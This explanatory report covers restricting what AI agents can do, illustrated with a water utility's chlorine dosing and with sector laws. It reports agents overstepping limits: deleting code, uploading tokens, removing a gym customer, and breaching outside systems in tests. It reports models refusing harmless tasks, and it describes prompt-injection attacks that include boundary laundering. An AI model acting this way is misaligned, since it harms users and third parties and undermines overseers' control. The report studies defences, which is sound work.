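Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as one that steers an agent towards the attacker's product in a list of valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

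### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The quarantined model processes emails, files and web pages but has no tools.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. One record contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The quarantined model might copy the instruction into the summary, but the program has no step that sends email, and it was complete before the record was fetched.

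Hidden text could still distort the summary, or change a recipient's address if the program takes the address from a file. The software that runs the program therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and can check it against a policy before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agents completed a comparable number of tasks.

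Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. They ran the job-applicant task with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent sent the messaging agent a sentence containing the summary. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole sentence as its user's request, read the hidden instruction, and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

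Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions, and the software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool.

### What the test results show

| Defence and test | Model | Successful attacks, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
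| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo | Average of five | 12.9% → 0.2% | Substantially fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo | Average of five | 12.9% → 0.0% | Generally slightly fewer than with CaMeL |
| CaMeL, AssetOpsBench | Average of five | Not tested | 21.6 points fewer |
| SecureClaw, AgentDojo | GPT-4o mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| SecureClaw, ASB | GPT-4o mini | 91.7% → 0.0% | Under attack: 0.9% → 88.9% |

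Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo to test teams of agents. AssetOpsBench consists of multi-step professional tasks. Readers cannot use the table to rank the defences, because the models and tests differ.

A defence can also achieve a low attack rate by blocking nearly everything. Faramesh, the defence that did not reduce leaks, stopped every attack in ASB, but agents using it completed only 3.7% of the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that change more as the agent works. Most of the defences let agents complete over half the AgentDojo tasks under attack. On the new tasks, all the defences built on GPT-4o sharply lowered task completion, and most achieved their low attack rates by blocking too much.

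AgentDojo has a flaw that affects results under attack. In one example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's details. The agent cannot complete that task even if it ignores the attack.

In these tests, newer models gain little protection from CaMeL and complete fewer tasks with it. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks on MultiAgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the two newer models' task completion rates by an average of 13.4 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on GPT-5.5's result, because attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in large-scale tests. The case for using CaMeL with these newer models therefore depends on attacks that MultiAgentDojo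 doesn't include.

A company could also ask a second language model to judge each action. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this on 45 computer tasks in which an agent could cause damage while following a harmless request, for example by overwriting the wrong file. The best judge classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly in a separate test. In full tasks, it reduced the share that the agent completed unsafely only from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks. Many of these cases would also be difficult to handle with fixed rules, because whether overwriting a file is safe depends on its contents.

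### Can a model learn to refuse unauthorised actions?

Developers already train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they could train agents in the same way. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that doing so confuses two kinds of harm. When a chatbot writes disinformation, the harm is in the text, no matter who asked for it. A model can learn from labelled examples which texts are harmful, and withholding such a text prevents the harm.

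The same command can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the user authorised and where the instruction came from. Deleting user 7731, for example, may be routine or sabotage. Let auth(a) be the authority that action a uses, and let G be the authority that the user granted. (Li and Zhao write A for the grant, but here A is the action space.) The action exceeds the user's grant if auth(a) is not contained in G. Li and Zhao argue that G is missing from the text the model receives, so training can teach it only superficial signs of danger, such as alarming words.

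They add that refusal is all or nothing. The right response is often to do the task with less authority, for example by searching one folder instead of the whole account.

Li and Zhao support their argument with earlier experiments. In one, hidden text contained a request for an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a user. The original model refused, but a version trained to resist such attacks deleted the user, as it did in 78% of similar cases. Models trained this way also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Similarly, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo. They suspect that it associated the setting with attacks.

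But developers can state the grant in the prompt. The utility could write, "You may order chlorine from these two suppliers, up to $5,000 a month." The model would then receive G, so the claim that the information must be missing is wrong. Li and Zhao's deletion example also counts against it, because the original model refused on the basis of the text alone.

Training can also make a model follow stated rules more reliably. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports this result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On the easiest AgentDojo tasks, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. The margins of error are wide, but the results show no sign of the loss of ability that Li and Zhao describe.

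Li and Zhao come closest to answering this objection when they discuss a defence that labels some inputs as untrusted. The defence requires someone to identify the dangerous text beforehand, and Li and Zhao report that it did worse in deployment than no defence. They also accept that nobody has worked out how to specify the permissions to grant for an open-ended task.

Putting a limit in the prompt does not enforce it, as Llama 3.1's attempts at forbidden transfers in the simulated bank showed. A prompt also gives the model no reliable way to recognise a forged change. If an email claims that the manager has raised the chlorine budget, the model has to judge whether to believe it, whereas Tang and colleagues' ledger would change only after the manager's consent had been verified. A prompt written at the start of the month also doesn't show how much of the $5,000 the utility has already spent.

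In both Progent and CaMeL, a language model turns the user's prompt into rules or a program before it reads any outside text, and ordinary software enforces the result. The utility should likewise put the $5,000 limit in both the prompt and the permission check. The prompt helps the model plan orders that fit the budget, while the check prevents it from spending more without the engineer's approval, even if it misreads something or is fooled by a forged email.

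## Where do restrictions fail, and what do they cost?

The utility's $5,000 limit works only if every order passes through the permission check. Similarly, the inequality W(A′) ≤ W(A) depends on A′ being the set of actions the system can actually take, but engineers usually work from a list. The list can differ from that set when an entry covers far more than its name suggests, when permissions are too broad or grow over time, or when the software enforces a different boundary from the one the engineers think they drew. Even an accurate list of single actions leaves out the sequences they can form.

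### One entry, countless actions

A command line runs whatever the model types, yet it takes up one row in a policy, like a tool that reads a sensor. A keyboard has 95 printable characters, so the model could type 95^20, or about 4 × 10^39, different strings of 20 characters, though nearly all of them would be gibberish.

A permission check can compare a dose with a numerical limit. To judge a command, it would have to determine what the resulting program will do, and computer scientists have proved that no method can do this for every program. Browser actions are also hard to judge, because a click may show a timetable on one site and send a payment on another. The same browser can be at level 2 or level 4, depending on the site and whose account is logged in.

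Suppose the utility lets its model run scripts on an office computer to draw charts of the sensor readings. If that computer can also reach the pump controller over the network, a script could change the dose directly, bypassing the "set the dose" tool and its cap of 2 milligrams per litre. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation rules out such unchecked routes. The engineers could cut the connection, or replace script access with a tool that accepts only a sensor's name and a range of dates. The narrow tool is safer, but someone has to build another one when the manager wants a different kind of report.

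Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how many users avoid these questions by writing rules that allow every command, or every program in a language such as Python. When Anthropic added a mode in which a second model approves actions, it made the software suspend these blanket rules, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never have reached the second model. Anthropic adds that any list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

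### Ten actions over twenty steps

A check that looks at one action at a time does not evaluate the sequence those actions form. Checking every possible sequence is also impractical. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps can follow 10^20 sequences, and a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years to finish.

At the utility, the model might take three permitted actions in one night. It marks the sensor at the North reservoir as unreliable, moves the technician's visit to the following week, and sets the dose to 0.5, the lowest value the policy allows. Each action could be sensible alone, but together they leave the reservoir at the minimum dose for a week, with no trusted sensor and nobody due to check it.

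The engineers could add a rule against postponing a visit to an unreliable sensor, but only if they thought of that combination first. Limits on running totals, like the monthly limit on chlorine orders, catch every sequence that adds up to too much of one thing. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, catches many sequences that leak data. Neither would catch the three actions above, which involve no large total and no secret data.

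Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that acceptable actions can gradually move the world into a state where the next ordinary action does harm. The number of dangerous sequences grows with length, though longer sequences aren't always more dangerous, so Osogami would limit how many steps an agent may take without a person's involvement. The argument assumes that designers can first remove every action that is unacceptable by itself. Osogami considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for that. Taken literally, this would exclude any agent with an unrestricted command line.

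Splitting the work among several agents makes such sequences harder to notice. If one agent at the utility managed the sensors, another the technicians and a third the doses, each would have taken only one permitted action that night. Osogami suggests that agents working together should report their actions to each other or to a central controller, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance.

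### More power than the task needs

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases of its agents going too far. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative its user had not intended. The agents could do this because they had access their tasks did not require.

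Li and Zhao's evidence that agents commonly use too much authority comes from *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study they ran with nine colleagues. *FORTIS* tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests involving email, online shopping and files. Each area had 20 "skills", each a set of written instructions for one kind of task, and between 56 and 62 tools. The researchers ranked skills and tools on five levels of privilege, from only observing to bulk changes and administration, but did not show the models the ranks.

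In the first test, with 600 requests, the model read a short description of each skill and picked one. To count unread emails, for example, it could choose a skill that only reads information about the mailbox or one that can also reorganise the whole mailbox. In the second test, with 1,543 requests, the model received a skill, its full instructions and every tool in that area. It then listed the tools it would call, but the researchers did not run the calls.

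The models failed the first test on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, mostly by choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary. In the second, they chose tools beyond the smallest sufficient set on 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The failure rates, which also include empty or unreadable answers, depended heavily on how the researchers built the request:

| Test | Kind of request | Lowest failure rate among the ten models | Highest |
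|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a skill | The authority needed is fairly clear | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Choose a skill | The verb has several meanings | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| Choose a skill | The wording suggests a wider scope than necessary | 75.3% | 87.3% |
| Choose tools | The tools needed are clear | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| Choose tools | The request mentions several targets | 12.2% | 68.0% |
| Choose tools | A broader tool needs fewer details | 75.0% | 97.8% |
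| Choose tools | The request is close to the skill's limits | 71.1% | 96.0% |

The broader tools were designed to be easier to use. For example, a narrow tool for counting emails needs a folder name and an account, while a broad one that summarises the whole inbox needs neither. Larger models were not reliably more careful. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on every kind of request, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

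These numbers probably overstate how often the models chose something dangerous. In the second test, any tool outside the reference answer counts as over-privilege, so an unnecessary read-only lookup is scored the same as a bulk deletion. No model matched the reference answer on more than 2.2% of the shopping requests, while the best reached 55.0% on email. Such low shopping scores across all ten models suggest that the reference answers were hard for anyone to infer. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 200 answers and agreed on 193, but they already knew how the benchmark worked.

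The prompts also didn't ask the models to use as little privilege as possible, because Li and colleagues wanted to measure the models' default behavior. A developer who cared about privilege would include that instruction, and the study doesn't show how much it would help. But the second test did state each skill's limits in plain language, and the models often exceeded them.

Li and Zhao make the results sound more uniform than they are. They write that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases, but this is true of only six of the ten models in the second test. GPT-5.4 gave no usable answer to 22.8% of requests and GPT-5.5 to 14.6%. They also report that end-to-end least privilege holds for under 15% of requests. This figure was not measured directly but comes from multiplying the best model's rates of exactly correct answers in the two tests (54.8% × 26.1% ≈ 14.3%). The calculation assumes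 that success in one test is independent of success in the other, and it counts answers that grant too little privilege as failures.

Even so, the models usually used the broader tool when it was more convenient. The researchers deliberately left every tool available. A developer could prevent many of these errors by connecting only the tools the current task needs, but this would mean more work whenever the task changes.

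Permissions can also widen over time. During a storm, the utility's engineer might raise the cap from 2 to 3 and add the West reservoir to the policy. If she forgets to reverse the changes, the model keeps the extra permissions after the storm. An expiry date on each change would remove them automatically, but could do so in the middle of a longer emergency.

### A boundary in the wrong place

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, discussed the case the next day. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD linked the case to specification gaming, in which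 a system achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted.

The booking system evidently let the assistant do things that its user was not entitled to do. Limits on the assistant might have prevented this, but so might better checks at the gym, which has no control over the agents its customers use. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and review their actions. It advises organisations that run online services to check who is using them and look for weaknesses that an agent could exploit.

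An approval gate would not necessarily have protected the other customer. The user might have refused to let the assistant remove someone from the list, or might have agreed in order to get the place. When an action affects a third party, the person approving it may benefit from the harm.

Laboratories have misplaced boundaries too. In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to contain them. In one case, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations for a time.

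In a misconfigured test, the engineers underestimate A and therefore W. They may let the system try things they would forbid elsewhere because they believe it can't affect anything outside the test. The mistake is hard to notice from the written policy, which may be correct. Someone has to test the actual connections and retest them after each change.

### Tools, agents and services

Benchmarks measure the usefulness lost to particular defences, such as the tasks that agents leave unfinished under CaMeL. More is lost if people give up the agent altogether and use a system that only advises them. Researchers were arguing about this loss well before language models could use tools.

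In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for overlooking the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both systems first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the result for a person, including other options and likely consequences, while an agent carries out the action.

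*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the main example, Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky believed that a very intelligent system could work the same way and be extremely useful while being far safer than an agent. If asked to prevent human suffering, such a system might list both curing all diseases and killing everyone, but a person would read the list before anything happened. A tool of this kind stays at level 1 or 2 on the five-level scale.

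In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replies that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, faster software can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person, faster software can at most double its speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern recounts that in chess tournaments where humans played with computer help, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes.

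At the utility, suppose the model needs 10 seconds to work out a dose and the engineer needs 50 seconds to approve it. An instant model would make the process only 1.2 times as fast. Chlorine levels change over hours, so waiting a minute does the town almost no harm. The engineer's time matters more, because 200 approvals a day would take her nearly three hours. The economic argument for agents therefore depends on the work, and is overwhelming in high-speed trading but weak for a decision that someone makes once a month.

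Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, since a system that can act can choose which data to study, run experiments and use outside software. Gwern points out that an agent can always imitate a tool by only communicating, and offers this as a short proof that agents are at least as good. This is the inequality for benefit, B(A′) ≤ B(A), and it has the same weakness. It shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, but not how much better it is, if at all, and a real agent has to learn when not to use its extra actions. The same reasoning shows that the worst possible agent is at least as harmful as the worst possible tool.

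A tool might recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources. The tool itself may be the most effective of these resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. If the utility's manager asked how to keep chlorine steady at the lowest cost, the model could reasonably suggest connecting it to the pumps.

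Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, takes a position between the two. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with open-ended goals has no such limits.

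A service can still take actions. For example, the utility could use one to order this month's chlorine for up to $5,000, with access that ends when the order is complete. Drexler calls agents a class of products rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress", in a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*. Competition might therefore produce systems with many abilities but no single system that does everything. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he had not expected.

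Researchers can now test some of these predictions against usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. It also examined sessions in Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole tasks. Another Claude model classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves.

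The results support Gwern's claim that people want systems that act. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming more willing to let the agent work. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

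But most of this use looks more like Drexler's services than an agent with open-ended goals. The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. About 80% of the customers' tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it.

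The study can't resolve the debate, though. It counts only tool calls, so it omits customers who wanted advice and never connected a tool. It covers one company's models over a few months, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users arrived. On this evidence, Gwern was right that people would not settle for AI that was only a tool, but competition had not yet eliminated limits on what agents could do.

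### Approval in practice

Claude Code requires a person to approve each action by default, but users can turn this approval gate off. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic reports that people who still answered the prompts accepted 93% of them, and that users gradually stop paying close attention.

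If 93% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would also accept 93%, so the acceptance rate alone does not prove carelessness. Measuring how many errors human reviewers catch requires knowing which actions were wrong, and neither of Anthropic's reports includes this measurement.

Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Claude Code also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

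Interruptions may have little to do with safety, however. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't count how many. Interrupting also works only before an action is complete. A user who stops an agent halfway through rewriting a file can restore the old version, but interrupting doesn't help once an email has been sent.

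Only 0.8% of the customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would therefore ask less than once per 100 calls on average, so a person could give each request real attention. If the irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 55% of agents making 100 calls would make at least one (1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55). Irreversible calls are probably more concentrated, with many coding tasks containing none and some business tasks containing several.

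Anthropic advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells these agents and would benefit from looser rules, but its data suggest that people stop requiring approval for every action when they can. The data don't show that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would be a burden. Such a rule would be compatible with Anthropic's advice, provided that someone had correctly identified which actions staff could undo.

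The 0.8% figure comes mainly from office and coding work, and the utility could not rely on it. Staff cannot recall any of the 200 daily doses once the water has left the plant, so if every irreversible action needed approval, the engineer would again spend nearly three hours a day approving doses. She would do better to let the pumps run automatically between 0.5 and 2 and approve only the few doses outside that range.

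## Which actions do sector laws forbid AI or reserve for people?

Some laws resemble the utility's rule, which lets the pumps run at doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre and sends any other dose to an engineer. Regulators of weapons, cars, medicine and stock markets dealt with automated decisions well before language models could use tools. They restrict actions in four main ways.

| Form of restriction | What it would mean at the utility | Where it appears |
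|---|---|---|
| Ban | The model may never set a dose | Proposals on weapons, advice on industrial control |
| Decision reserved for a person | The engineer decides each dose | Nuclear weapons, medicine, credit, dismissal |
| Operating conditions | The model may set doses only while two sensors agree | Automated driving |
| Limit on size or rate | No dose above 2, and no more than three changes an hour | Speed caps on cars, order limits in trading |

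Binding bans are the rarest of the four in these sectors, although the EU AI Act, which covers many sectors, prohibits some uses. Some of the best-known restrictions are internal policies, contracts or advice rather than laws.

### Weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval after someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that its operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. Whatever equipment they use, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

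The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

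The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would have more autonomy but the same action space, since the same weapons would fire at the same kinds of target. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

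Governments have made stronger promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Their statement is a political commitment, with no treaty and no means of inspection. It is also narrower than the American promise because it covers only the decision. An AI system could still analyse the radar data used to warn a leader of an attack, and a leader with a few minutes to respond would have little chance to check the analysis.

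Negotiators have spent more than a decade on international rules for other autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

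The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed to the proposed approach. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants one that combines two of the four forms by banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting the rest.

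### A ban written into a contract

A 2026 dispute over AI and weapons concerned restrictions set by a company rather than by law. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

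In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. When Anthropic still refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

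The restriction was technically weak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them, and the monitoring software could not intervene. The software therefore did not remove the forbidden actions from A. If the Pentagon had connected Claude to a weapon, Anthropic would have had contractual grounds to complain but no way to stop the weapon from firing.

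Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026, the district court in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that the designation also violated a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a separate law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The majority considered it the Secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

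On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

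Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither will settle whether an AI system may control a weapon. Even if Anthropic wins, its terms bind only customers who accept them, and other buyers can go to a company that doesn't impose the restriction.

### Power stations and waterworks

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The guidance comes close to a ban by advising that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, and the definition covers systems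 that deliver chemical agents, which would include a chlorine pump.

The guidance is advice on what owners and operators "should" do. It creates no penalty for those who don't follow it, although other laws may still apply if a plant harms someone.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. If the AI fails, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

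CISA prefers a one-way flow of data, in which the plant sends out what the AI needs and gives it no standing connection back in. Language models mostly belong on the business network, where they can analyse exported data. Simpler predictive models can work closer to the machinery, for example by detecting a fault before a generator breaks down. The guidance's example of such a system has read-only access and recommends when to do maintenance.

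A cautious utility would therefore keep its language model at level 2, where the model could read exported sensor data and recommend a dose while a conventional controller ran the pumps. The utility might argue that the model could also choose doses between 0.5 and 2, because its engineers made the safety decision when they set that range. But a week at the minimum dose could still be unsafe, so the argument would be stronger if the conventional controller could override the model whenever a second sensor gave a conflicting reading.

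The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Procedures that rely on an engineer as a safeguard are less effective if she hasn't set a dose herself for two years.

### Cars

Rules for automated driving make more use of operating conditions. UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. In its original form, the system could operate only

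- on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic,
- at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and
- without changing lanes by itself.

If the system reaches the limits of these conditions, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally at least 10 seconds after the signal.

Countries relaxed the regulation in an amendment that took effect in January 2023. It raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed automated lane changes, but it kept the restrictions on the type of road. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at the new maximum has (130/60)² ≈ 4.7 times as much as at the old one. In the 10 seconds that a driver has to take over, it covers about 360 metres instead of 170. Manufacturers still have to prove that their systems can handle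 the higher speeds, and they have raised speeds more slowly than the regulation allows. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's system for 60 kilometres per hour in 2021 and for 95 in December 2024.

Manufacturers must meet the regulation to get their vehicles approved in the countries that apply it. In the United States, which does not take part in that system, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards.

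The UN's newer rules rely less on fixed numerical limits. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved draft global rules for automated driving systems and sent them to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to consider them in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer defines the conditions in which its system may drive, then presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in those conditions. The system is judged against a competent and careful human driver. The draft allows for systems that drive in cities, which Regulation 157 excludes, but a safety case is much harder for an inspector to check than a speed cap.

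### Medicine

US law draws its line between software that advises a clinician and software that it regulates as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
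3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

A program that looks for tumours in a scan is a medical device, but one that compares a patient's records with published guidelines, suggests a drug and shows the reasons for its suggestion may be exempt. The exempt software can only inform and recommend, so its action space is small, and the law leaves the decision to the clinician.

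The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in guidance that, unlike the conditions themselves, is not binding. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to say that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. The FDA can reverse this enforcement policy more easily than Congress can amend the act.

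The fourth condition works like an approval gate. It relies on clinicians to reject bad advice when they can see the reasons for it. Several experiments have tested whether they do, and the results are discouraging.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the study shows how strongly the advice influenced the readers but not whether they would have done better alone.

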